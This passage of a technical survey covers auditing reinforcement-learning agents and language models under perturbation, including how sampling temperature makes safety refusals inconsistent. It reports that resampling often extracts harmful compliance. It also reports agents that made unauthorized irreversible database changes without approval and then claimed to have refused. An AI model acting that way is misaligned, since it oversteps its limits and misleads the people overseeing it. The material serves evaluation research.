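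Zhang and colleagues then tested the finished agents on their training levels with added noise, as Atari evaluators did. Agents trained on 10 levels kept high scores with sticky actions, random starting positions, or both. When the researchers varied the strength of the sticky actions, the curves for these agents looked almost identical to those for agents trained on 10,000 levels, although only the latter solved new levels.

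Unlike the Brute, the maze agents chose their actions based on the state of the game. They had learned something like a lookup table that gave a good move for each familiar position. These included positions next to the usual route, because the agents had sampled their actions in training and often strayed a little. When a sticky action put them one cell away from where they would otherwise have been, they walked back.

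The type of sticky action also made the test easy. In the main version, the game substituted the move the agent had chosen one step earlier, and a good move for the previous cell is usually still good in the next one. In one run, a 10-level agent collected every reward even though the game used the old move 99% of the time. In another version, the game repeated the last move it had actually carried out. At 99%, every agent stood still, so the test made agents fail but still did not separate those that had memorized from those that had not.

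Random starts disturb the agent more. Zhang and colleagues show an agent trained on 10 levels that solved a familiar maze from the usual start but, from a different corner, stayed trapped until time ran out. An agent trained on 10,000 levels handled the same start easily. They chose these runs by hand as illustrations, and the 10-level agents' average scores in the simplest mazes remained high even with random starts.

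Random starts also fail to detect some kinds of memorization. In another experiment, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward at random in every training level, so an agent could do well only by memorizing which objects gave positive rewards in each maze. One agent trained on 1,000 such levels learned to navigate from any position and also memorized the rewards. Moving its starting point within a familiar maze could not reveal that memorization, because the objects and their rewards stayed the same.

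The high scores on the noisy test are accurate if the agent will only ever run in its ten training mazes, where memorization does no harm. They are badly misleading if it will face new mazes, because the auditor varied the agent's moves but not the maze. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separate test levels even for games that are already noisy.

### Giving control back after a disturbance

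Witty and colleagues, also in 2018, tried to find where a trained agent stops playing competently. They sorted a game's states into three kinds. *On-policy* states are those the agent normally reaches from its usual start. *Off-policy* states are those it doesn't normally reach but another way of playing would. *Unreachable* states are valid states that no way of playing can reach from the usual start. For instance, if a game always begins at the left edge of a board and every move goes right, a cell on the left edge far above the start is unreachable.

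A later paper, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), defines a state as reachable if some policy could encounter it during training. It also gives a reason to expect agents to play poorly off-policy. Once an agent has found the best way to play from its usual starting states, it gains nothing in training from learning to act well elsewhere. An agent that plays badly after a disturbance may therefore have learned what its training rewarded.

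Witty and colleagues worked with Amidar, in which the player walks along a grid of tracks, earns points for each segment it covers for the first time, and has to avoid five enemies. The agent was a version of DQN. They put it into off-policy states in three ways:

- The agent played normally for between 100 and 900 steps, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then regained control.
- It took over from a position in a game that a person had been playing (*human starts*).
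- It took over from a position in another trained agent's game (*agent swaps*).

In all three tests, the unaltered policy makes every decision after the handover. Its behavior from then on is therefore evidence of what the deployed agent would do if it reached the same state, but not of how often that behavior would occur in deployment.

The agent consistently overestimated how well it would do after a handover. In ordinary games, the difference between its predicted and actual rewards was small and about as often positive as negative. In off-policy and unreachable states, the predictions were too high, and across the experiments larger overestimates were correlated with lower scores. Such errors matter more here than in Jang and colleagues' study because a DQN agent chooses actions by their predicted values. Even so, they change its behavior only if they change which action ranks first,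 so an equal overestimate for every action would have no effect on its play.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, ran the agent-swap test on a much larger scale. They trained 160 agents to move four kinds of simulated robot, took states from the middle of each agent's most successful runs, and had other agents continue from there. Random actions may leave an agent in a position from which no agent could recover. These states avoid that problem because the original agent went on to do well from them.

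PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot fell in 3.9% of ordinary runs and in 81.6% of runs they took over from other PPO agents. For SAC, a method that encourages varied actions during training, the rate rose from 0.9% to 38%. Each humanoid agent had settled on its own posture for balancing, so an agent taking over had to change the previous agent's posture without falling. With a four-legged robot, which is hard to tip over, PPO agents failed in only about 3.5% of takeovers.

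Robustness to one perturbation did not carry over to another. Some of the agents had been trained to withstand small errors in their observations, but when one of these agents took over a two-legged walking robot from another, it still failed about 76% of the time.

Two agents could also differ much more than ordinary runs showed. Lan and colleagues trained new SAC agents, sometimes starting them from states those agents had reached in earlier runs. In ordinary tests of the humanoid, the original agents failed 0.6% of the time and the new ones 0.5%. When they took over from other SAC agents, the rates were 38% and 6%. That difference would matter to anyone who expected the robot to be pushed or to take over from a human operator.

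The value estimates were more useful here than in Amidar. On their own humanoid states, SAC agents predicted an average value of 590. On states from other SAC agents, their average prediction was 305 when they went on to succeed and 103 when they failed. The two results are compatible because Witty and colleagues compared predictions with actual rewards, while Lan and colleagues compared predictions across states. A prediction can drop in a dangerous state and still be too high. A drop in predicted value may therefore serve as a warning, although the groups overlap enough that any fixed threshold would misclassify some states.

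### Positions that normal play cannot produce

The worst failures Witty and colleagues found were in states that can't be reached by playing the game. They built their own version of Amidar so that they could edit the game before play began. In their main example, they filled in one segment of track, which left the agent less to do to finish the level, but the agent earned only about a tenth of its usual reward. When they filled in up to four segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering any segments.

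New agents were trained directly on each edited game to check that it was still playable. They earned 90% of the normal score with moved starting positions and 77% with filled segments, so the original agent's failures in those versions were due to the agent, not the edits making the game unplayable. But an agent trained with some enemies removed earned only 14%, so a low score in that version is weak evidence about the original agent.

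The edited Amidar games started with a segment already filled in or the player in a new position. No sequence of actions can change how a game starts, so these results do not mean that 20 random actions would leave the agent standing still. The agent's failure in the edited games is relevant to deployment only if deployed games can also start that way.

Recent work has found the same brittleness in many more games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) edited the memory of Atari games while they ran, mostly to make them easier. In one version of Freeway the cars stand still, and in one of Space Invaders the shields are a few pixels to the right. The agents had trained with sticky actions at the usual 25%. The most robust of the standard agents lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 altered games. More than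 120 people played the original games and then the altered ones, and their average scores rose in 13 of the 15. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but the agents' losses are too large for it to explain the contrast.

In Pong, sticky actions did not prevent agents from learning a shortcut. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so an agent can return the ball by watching the opponent's paddle. The shortcut stops working in an altered version where the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent. Random actions by the agent would probably not expose the shortcut, because the opponent still follows the ball however the agent moves.

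Versions like this one change how the game responds as well as where it starts, so they go further than Witty and colleagues' unreachable states. They give strong evidence about what the agent relies on, but no evidence that it plays ordinary Pong badly. A deployed agent that only meets the ordinary opponent will keep its high score.

### Persistent noise, one-off noise or new starts

An auditor's choice of test should follow from what might go wrong in deployment.

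| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions throughout | Fixed sequences of moves; damage from slips that also happen in deployment | Mixes harm done by the random actions with poor recovery; can break loops that trap the deployed agent |
| A few random actions, then the deployed policy | Failure to recover from nearby states | Problems in states that a few random actions seldom reach |
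| Takeover from a person or another agent | Dependence on the agent's own habits, such as one posture | Failures may be in states that deployment never reaches |
| Edited levels or starting positions | Memorized levels; reliance on shortcuts | Some edits are impossible in deployment or make the game harder |

Persistent noise is the right test when deployment has similar noise, as with a robot whose motors sometimes respond late. The noisy policy is then close to the deployed system, so its average score is informative about deployed performance. Otherwise, one-off noise is easier to interpret because the auditor can separate behavior during the random actions from behavior afterwards.

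Suppose an auditor saves 1,000 positions from deployed rollouts and continues each one twice, once undisturbed and once after ten random actions. In the disturbed runs, 120 games are lost during the random actions, before the agent regains control. The agent loses 132 (15%) of the other 880, compared with 44 (5%) when it continues from the same positions undisturbed. This increase is evidence that the agent recovers poorly or that the random actions had already ruined some positions. A test with persistent noise would also have counted the 120 early losses in its score, although they are not evidence about the agent's decisions.

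To tell whether the agent recovers poorly or the position is hopeless, the auditor can test another capable agent from the same states. Repeating the test with one, five and twenty random actions would show how far the agent can be pushed from its usual path and still recover.

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a convenient format for such tests. Each test case consists of a starting state and a key that fixes all the simulator's randomness, so the auditor can run the same case before and after a change to the agent. The paper makes stochastic policies deterministic by always taking their most likely action. For an agent that samples its actions in deployment, this recreates the problem with the Breakout and Qbert scores. The auditor should let such an agent sample and run each starting state many times, because a single run cannot distinguish a state where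 the agent always fails from one where it fails one time in ten.

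## Explaining a control policy from states it rarely reaches

Test scores measure how well an agent performs, but an auditor usually also wants to know how it chooses its actions. The auditor can watch selected rollouts, work out which parts of the input affect a choice, or fit a simpler model that copies the agent. All these methods start from a set of states, and different sets can produce different explanations of the same policy.

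*Shapley values* divide the credit for a decision among the features of the input. Each feature's credit is the average change in the policy's output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fills in the unknown features from states that the policy visits, so the credit depends on the rollouts.

Suppose a warehouse robot sounds a warning whenever it moves fast. In deployment, it spends half its time moving fast in the left lane and half moving slowly in the right lane. An auditor wants to explain a warning in the left lane. Before either feature is known, the chance of a warning is 50%. In deployed rollouts, learning either the speed or the lane raises it to 100%, and learning the other adds nothing, so each feature gets a credit of 0.25. If the auditor adds random lane changes, the lane no longer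 predicts the speed, and speed gets the full credit of 0.5. This second explanation is closer to how the policy works, since the robot would also sound the warning if it moved fast in the right lane. Deployed rollouts can't show this because they contain no such state.

### Videos of an agent in unfamiliar rooms

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, wanted to help people predict what an agent will do when it starts somewhere new. Ordinary videos are of little use for this, because a well-trained agent that always starts in one room may take nearly the same route every time. Their method has four steps:

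1. Run the agent from its usual start and pause at a random point.
2. Let a second policy, the explorer, steer to an unfamiliar state.
3. Give control back to the agent for the rest of the rollout.
4. Show people what the agent does from there.

The explorer uses only legal moves, so every state it finds is reachable in the training environment. The agent's own policy makes every decision after the handover, as in the tests by Witty and colleagues.

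Frost and colleagues tested the method on online workers, using an agent in a grid of four connected rooms. Each participant watched ten videos and answered ten questions. One group saw random ordinary rollouts, another saw ordinary rollouts that contained the agent's most certain decisions, and a third saw rollouts that began where the explorer had stopped. In the first task, the agent was in a room where it usually failed, and participants picked its real behavior from three videos. In the second, they predicted whether it would reach its goal.

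| Videos shown | Picked the real behavior | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary rollouts | 4% | 63% |
| Most certain decisions | 15% | 64% |
| Rollouts after exploration | 36% | 69% |

The explorer's videos led to significantly better answers only on the first task, where guessing would have scored 33%. They therefore seem to have helped mainly by keeping people from being misled. Ordinary videos showed the agent succeeding, and one of the two wrong options in the first task was a policy that always succeeded, which probably explains the very low scores of people who watched those videos. Frost and colleagues also noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

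The first task had only ten participants per group. The explorer was a hand-written program that could reach any part of a simple grid, and an auditor of a real robot would rarely have such a program. If the deployed agent never starts in other rooms, the explorer's videos could also give people too low an opinion of it.

### Searching for starts that produce varied behavior

*REACT* (Altmann, Davignon et al., 2024) searches for a small set of starting positions from which a policy behaves in different ways. It encodes each position as a string of bits and runs the policy from ten random positions. It then creates new positions by combining parts of two strings or flipping a single bit, runs the policy from those too, and keeps the ten highest-scoring positions. After 40 rounds, the auditor watches the rollouts from the ten remaining positions.

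A rollout's score, or *fitness*, depends on how much it differs from the others:

F = D + min √[(L − L′)² + (C − C′)²].

D is the distance between the rollout's route and the nearest other route, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. L is the share of all positions that the rollout visits, and C is the average probability that the policy gave the actions it took. L′ and C′ are the same quantities for another rollout, and the minimum is reached at the most similar one. Suppose a rollout visits 13% of the grid with C = 0.91, and the most similar other rollout visits 10% with C = 0.95. The second term is then √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. If D is 0.20, the fitness is 0.25.

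This score does not depend on the reward. Altmann and colleagues hoped to find rollouts in which the policy is uncertain, but a difference in either direction raises the score, so an unusually certain rollout can score just as high.

In a grid with holes, the policy they studied reached its goal from the usual start but failed from some other starting cells, with returns that indicate it had moved into a hole. This supports a conditional claim about what the policy does from those cells. They also suggested that the policy could be called robust, because the middle half of the returns in the chosen set were above zero. The set can't support that claim, because the search picked rollouts for being unlike each other. If the policy failed from 2% of cells, the search might fill half the set with failures if they looked different, or keep only one if they all looked alike.

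Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) compared the method with random starts in a longer version of the work, *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, using a measure they call fidelity. Fidelity is the average gap between each rollout's return and the mean size of the returns, with more weight for longer rollouts, so it measures how varied the outcomes are. In their tests the usual start always scored zero, although its rollouts would be the most faithful record of a policy that always starts there.

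REACT scored 0.84 on this measure for a robot arm early in training, against 0.11 for random starts. Random starts scored higher after more training (1.68 against 1.37) and for the fully trained policy (0.17 against 0.14). REACT also beat random starts in two grids, but with policies whose training had stopped early. Its advantage is clearest for partly trained policies, while auditors usually examine fully trained ones. Neither version includes a user study, and the mixed results from Frost and colleagues are a reason not to assume that more varied rollouts lead to better predictions.

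### Mapping the states around one decision

In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) start from a single decision and measure how far the state can change before the policy chooses a different action. Their method applies to deterministic policies whose states consist of separate variables, such as a row, a column and a destination. Changing a number by one, or swapping one category for another, counts as one step.

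The algorithm queries the policy in every state one step away and keeps the states where the action is the same. It repeats this from each state it keeps until it finds no more. The states it keeps form the *robustness region*. The closest states with a different action are the *minimal counterfactuals*, which show the smallest changes that would alter the decision.

In the game Taxi, for example, the agent collects a passenger on a 5×5 grid and drives to one of four destinations. When the taxi is in the passenger's cell, the trained agent picks the passenger up. The robustness region for this decision has only three states, which differ only in the destination. If the taxi is one cell further along, the agent drives instead. The region for another decision, driving south towards the passenger, has 125 states.

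Both sizes make sense, because a pickup works in only one cell while driving south is right in many situations. A small region is not a flaw in itself, since a good policy may well go straight in one cell and turn in the next. Elashkin and Grumberg describe a decision in a different grid game as brittle because its region has only two states, but the auditor also has to check whether the action in the neighboring state is wrong.

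The maps are exact, since the algorithm queries the policy itself rather than an approximation, but they don't show how often the agent visits each state. Elashkin and Grumberg point out that a region can include states the agent could never reach, and only 404 of Taxi's 500 states are reachable. A region of 125 states is a quarter of the total, but it could account for most of the taxi's decisions in deployment or very few.

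For an agent that samples its actions, a map of the most likely action can also miss large changes, because that action may stay the same while its probability falls from 99% to 51%. An auditor could instead keep only the states where every action's probability stays within a chosen margin of its original value.

### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

A *saliency map* is an image that marks the parts of the input that seem to matter for a decision. One method blurs a small patch of the screen and measures how much the network's action scores change. Others mask whole objects or calculate how sensitive the scores are to each pixel. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that saliency maps were the most common method among 54 works on explaining agents' actions.

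Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three claims themselves, on agents that played Breakout and Amidar, by editing the game state and checking whether the maps changed as each claim implied.

The first claim was that the Breakout agent aims at tunnels, the gaps that the ball makes in the wall of bricks. These gaps can be bright on the map. If the agent had learned a general concept of a tunnel, a gap should stay bright wherever it is. But when the researchers moved the wall sideways, the gap became dimmer on the left and brighter on the right. Mirroring the whole scene did not preserve the pattern either, so the claim did not hold for tunnels in general.

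The second claim was that the Amidar agent notices nearby enemies and so avoids them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one enemy's brightness rose slightly as it came closer, while another's fell slightly. Moving the enemies by hand had almost no effect. The claim had already failed on ordinary play, so an auditor should try that easier check before editing anything.

The third claim concerned the score displayed on the Amidar screen, which was often as bright as the player on the saliency map. The agent might have been using the score to track its place on a familiar route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, often because it died early, so the score did affect its play. But the score stayed about as bright on the map in every version, and changes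 in brightness were only weakly correlated with changes in reward, so the map didn't show how the agent used the score. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish explanations by themselves.

Only some of these edited states could occur in deployment. A mirrored wall might arise if the ball had taken a different course, but the score never counts down in the real game. As with the altered version of Pong, the agent's response to the countdown is evidence of what it relies on, but does not show that it plays the ordinary game badly. If the deployed Breakout agent always opens its tunnel on the right, a claim about that tunnel alone could still be true.

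Even a saliency map of a deployed state depends on altered images, since it is made by blurring patches of the screen, which the real game never does. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's response to such an image may not be meaningful. Programs that generate altered states can have the same problem. The survey includes a generated frame from the game Ms Pac-Man that was supposed to illustrate when an agent would move left, but the Ms Pac-Man character is missing.

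### Decision trees that copy the policy

A *surrogate model* is a simpler model that copies a policy's choices. It is often a decision tree, which picks an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. Qian and colleagues define a surrogate's *fidelity* as the share of states in which it picks the same action as the policy. The REACT work uses the same term for a measure that does not capture agreement. Fidelity in Qian and colleagues' sense depends on which states the auditor includes.

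In the side-room game with 20-step recovery, random actions put the agent in the side room for about half of all states. Suppose a tree agrees with the policy in 99% of side-room states and 90% of normal states. On noisy rollouts split evenly between the two, its fidelity is

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 90% = 94.5%.

The deployed agent never enters the side room, so the tree's fidelity in deployment is 90%. The tree disagrees with the policy almost twice as often in deployment as in the noisy rollouts. If recovery took 100 steps, the side room would make up 83% of the noisy states and the measured fidelity would rise to 97.5%, even with the same tree and policy.

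Noise also affects which tree the auditor gets. A tree small enough to read has only a few questions. If half the data comes from the side room, many of those questions may be about that room. Qian and colleagues avoid this by fitting their trees only to states the policy visits in its own games.

One of their agents illustrates a limit of that approach. In Ms Pac-Man it took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a decision tree with no splits copied it perfectly. The tree is correct for those rollouts but gives no information about the agent's choices elsewhere. The rollouts were also deterministic, and the same network might have acted differently if it had sampled its actions.

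Adding noise does not guarantee wider coverage, because random actions can miss states that a skilled policy reaches regularly. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) describes a surrogate trained on random control actions to model the environment, a heated fluid. A good controller merges the fluid's four circulating cells into two, but the random actions rarely did so, and the surrogate could not predict the two-cell states.

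A tree with high fidelity can also get the most important decisions wrong. For one agent in a moon-landing game, Qian and colleagues' tree agreed with the policy in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its return when it replaced the policy. A second surrogate, based on logistic regression, agreed in 73% of states and earned 198%. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure. That is reasonable for someone who wants a readable replacement, but an auditor wants a description of the existing policy, and a surrogate that earns about twice the policy's return behaves differently from it.

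When a surrogate plays, it also reaches states that the original policy rarely visits. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to copy a scripted player in a shooting game. The model matched the script's decisions 98.4% of the time on states from the script's play, but only 88.8% of the time on states from its own. When an enemy was in view, nearly half of the state descriptions the model received had never occurred in its training data.

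The VIPER method addresses this problem. As *MAVIPER* (2022) describes it, the method lets the tree play, records what the original policy would have done in each state the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to the growing dataset. It gives more weight to states where the worst action would hurt performance most. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that copies generally played better when trained on states they reached themselves than when trained only on states the original policy reached.

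VIPER's training data includes states that only its trees reached, which is good preparation for a tree that will control the robot. If the tree only explains the deployed policy, its mistakes don't affect which states the robot reaches, so the auditor should measure its fidelity in the states the deployed policy reaches. A fidelity score calculated on VIPER's training data would also include the states that only the trees reached.

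### Reporting deployed and perturbed states separately

An auditor can avoid most of these errors by labeling each explained state as coming from a deployed rollout, from the deployed policy's play after a disturbance, or from a direct edit of the game. For a disturbance, the label should include its type and the number of steps since it ended. For an edit, the label should record whether any sequence of actions could lead to the same state, if known. Blurred or masked images need their own label even when the original frame came from deployment.

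The next step is to repeat the analysis on new deployed rollouts. For a surrogate, this means scoring the existing tree on the new states and also fitting a second tree to deployed rollouts for comparison. Suppose the two trees in the side-room game have the following fidelity:

| States used for scoring | Tree fitted to noisy rollouts | Tree fitted to deployed rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed rollouts | 90% | 96% |
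| Side room, after a random action | 99% | 60% |

The second tree describes ordinary behavior better, while the first is more accurate about what happens after a disturbance. Weighting the two rows equally would give averages of 94.5% for the first tree and 78% for the second, making the first look better for deployment too. If the auditor later learned that disturbances put the deployed agent in the side room 2% of the time, the correct averages would be 90.2% for the first tree and 95.3% for the second.

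The two analyses may also give different reasons for the same decision, as they do for the warehouse robot. The auditor should report both results and the states each one comes from.

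## Auditing language models with changed temperature or noisy weights

Auditors of language models often change the policy by setting a different sampling temperature or adding random noise to the network's weights. Temperature changes how the software picks tokens from the model's outputs, while weight noise changes the model itself.

The earlier coding agent has a 51% chance of asking before it deletes a file and otherwise deletes it straight away. At T = 0.5 the chance of asking is 52%, and at T = 2 it is 50.5%, but the temperature doesn't change the network's scores. Noise in the weights can change them. If it raised the score for deleting by 1, the agent would delete without asking 72% of the time. An auditor who knows the original scores can calculate the effect of a new temperature on the next choice, but has to run the noisy network to find the effect of the noise.

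### Refusals that change from one reply to the next

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how consistently models refuse harmful requests. The 876 prompts came from two public test sets and asked for harmful content directly, without tricks to get around a refusal. Larsen ran four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each (a seed fixes the software's random draws), for a total of 20 replies per prompt from each model. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

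Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 replies. The table gives the share whose label changed among the five replies at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
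| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Many of these changes were between a refusal and partial help. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 replies. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. For that 11.4% of prompts, a model complied fully in some replies and refused or helped only partly in others. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable, so a different mix of prompts would have given different percentages.

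The totals also depend on the number of replies. If a model has a 5% chance of complying with a prompt and otherwise refuses, the label will change in 23% of five-reply tests and 64% of twenty-reply tests. These percentages are therefore comparable only between tests with equal numbers of replies.

### Why greedy replies still vary

The seed should make no difference under greedy decoding, yet Llama gave five identical replies to only 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 to only 17.6%. The likely cause is rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, which means that adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explaining that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load, which can alter the calculation for each request. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one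 greedy decoding picks, and so change all the later text.

The judge could also label the same text differently on different occasions, because Larsen had left it at its default temperature of 1. Among prompts with five identical greedy replies, the judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. So at least 9 of the 81 Qwen 2.5 prompts that changed label at T = 0 did so only because of the judge. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other Qwen 2.5 prompts, it could account for about 51 of the 81. This estimate is rough because the replies that varied may have been easier or harder to label. The same calculation for Llama gives about one prompt out of 45, so nearly all of Llama's label changes probably came from changes in the text.

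An auditor can measure judge error by submitting the same replies several times, and can also remove the arithmetic variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a program that runs language models. The mode makes SGLang 34% slower on average. It also accepts a fixed seed at temperatures above zero, which helps an auditor reproduce a harmful reply, but a hundred runs with one seed still count as one sample of the model's behavior.

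### Steady averages, unsteady prompts

In Larsen's data, full compliance was lowest at T = 1 (3.0%), but the most prompts also changed label at that temperature, 19.4% on average compared with 7.8% at T = 0. Someone who read only the compliance rate could conclude that T = 1 was the safest setting. Larsen suggests that replies at T = 1 were less coherent and so failed to engage with the request. This is plausible because Larsen had turned off the filters that remove unlikely tokens, and the judge had no label for garbled text.

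An average can also stay the same while individual prompts become less predictable. Suppose one model always complies with the same 6 prompts out of 100, and another complies half the time with 12 prompts. Both have an average compliance rate of 6%. If an auditor tests the second model twice, each test will find about six harmful replies, but on average only three prompts will produce one both times. A user who sends each prompt five times will get a harmful reply to 6 prompts from the first model and, on average, to between 11 and 12 from the second.

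Retrying worked well against Larsen's models. About 13% of prompt and model combinations produced full compliance at least once in 20 replies. For half of those combinations, a user would need about two attempts or fewer on average.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tests whether attacks can make agents behave unsafely. It ran 60 cases three times and found that the attacks' overall success rate changed little between runs. This supports its use of the overall rate, but the rate could have been stable even if different attacks had succeeded each time.

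### Refusals at high temperature

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) studied higher temperatures with unlikely tokens filtered out, which keeps most text coherent. They tested seven models of up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should answer. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten more replies at each of several temperatures.

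At T = 2, an average of 91.9% of these replies were still coherent refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten replies was a coherent non-refusal. If every reply had the same 8.1% chance of not being a coherent refusal, 57% of prompts would have at least one such reply in ten. The non-refusals therefore probably cluster on certain prompts, although the 8.1% also includes some garbled replies.

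Some lost refusals are harmless, because the models had also refused some harmless prompts. Howard and colleagues separately checked prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, and only 0.72% to 1.40% of the replies at T = 2 were harmful. An auditor with a limited budget could therefore start by resampling the harmful prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding, since a greedy test doesn't show which refusals are fragile.

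Counting refusals by their opening words would give the wrong total. On prompts that Qwen 2.5 refused under greedy decoding, 43% of its replies at temperature 2 departed from the greedy wording within four tokens, but about half of those were still refusals, worded differently.

Howard and colleagues also propose a remedy. The software first decodes greedily until it can tell whether the reply is a refusal. If it is, the software returns that reply; otherwise, it starts again and samples at the high temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. If a service includes this step, it is part of the deployed policy, and an auditor who sampled from the model without it would overestimate how many refusals are lost. Likewise, if a service runs at T = 1, an auditor can use the results at T = 2 to identify prompts worth testing again, but not to estimate what users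 will see.

### Larger models and agents

Both refusal studies used models that are small by current standards, and each test involved a single reply. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models, some much larger, as agents in simulated business software. Khurdi compared the database before and after each run and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task. All 2,128 runs used a temperature of 0.6.

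In one task, the agent had to wait for a review board before it made a change. Claude Opus 4.6 made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time. With only 32 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 33%. This task was the only one of the 20 on which Opus 4.6 caused damage. The larger of two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, made the unauthorized change in 12 of 32 runs. No model caused damage on every run of any task.

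Because Khurdi used only one temperature, these results show how much behavior varies at that temperature but not how changing the temperature affects it. Khurdi also found that one family of models sometimes made the unauthorized change and then reported that it had refused. A judge like Larsen's, which reads only the reply, would have labeled those runs as refusals.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, varied the temperature across 60,000 runs of coding agents. With one set of tools, the agent DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of its tasks at T = 1 and 20.4% at T = 0. Devstral 2, a much larger model with 123 billion parameters, solved 63.5% at T = 0.2 and 63.8% at T = 0. The temperature change was far smaller for Devstral 2, so the comparison does not show that larger models are less sensitive to temperature.

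Even with greedy decoding, ten runs of DeepSWE-preview through the full set of tasks scored from 18.2% to 21.4%. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of tokens, after which the agents tried different solutions. A rounding difference can therefore affect an agent more than it affects a chatbot that gives one short answer. But these scores measure coding success, and harmful actions may respond differently to temperature.

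### Choosing a temperature and a number of samples

An auditor making a claim about deployment should use the deployed temperature and all other deployed sampling settings. Different temperatures are useful mainly for finding out what a model can do.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured the chance that a model answers a question correctly at different temperatures, typically using 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The models had up to 20 billion parameters. Almost every question fitted one of two patterns. In one, the model always succeeds at T = 0 and does worse as the temperature rises. In the other, it always fails at T = 0, does best at some higher temperature, then gets worse. The second group includes easy questions that the model usually gets right with a little randomness, but a test at T = 0 would record complete failure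 on them. The best temperature also differs from question to question, so an auditor should try several before claiming that a model cannot do something.

| Claim | Temperature | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| How often users encounter a behavior | Deployed | One or a few for each of many prompts from real use |
| What the model usually does on a given prompt | Deployed | Enough to establish the most common label |
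| A behavior on a given prompt is rarer than some limit | Deployed | About 3 divided by the limit, none showing the behavior |
| The model is able to do a task | Several | Many; one verified success can be enough |

Larsen calculated how often a smaller sample of Llama's replies to a prompt had the same most common label as all five replies.

| Temperature | Agreement with one reply | Agreement with three replies |
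|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends one reply per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These numbers come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the majority of five replies is only an estimate of what the model usually does.

They are also far too small for finding uncommon behavior. If a model complies with a harmful prompt 10% of the time, its usual response is a refusal, and three replies will all miss the compliance 73% of the time. The chance of seeing a behavior of probability p at least once in n replies is

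1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An auditor needs 29 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that appears in 10% of replies, and 299 if it appears in 1%. For Claude Opus 4.6 and the review board, where the rate is 5 in 32, the auditor needs 18. Repeated sampling becomes impractical for much rarer behaviors, so auditors have to find other ways to estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a prompt produces the behavior.

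A claim about how often users encounter a behavior depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of samples per prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains why with a test in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. If the model answers each question once, the variance of its score per question is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the model's sampling. Repeated sampling can remove only the variance due to sampling. With a total of 1,000 answers, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions answered once and 3.2 for 100 questions answered ten times.

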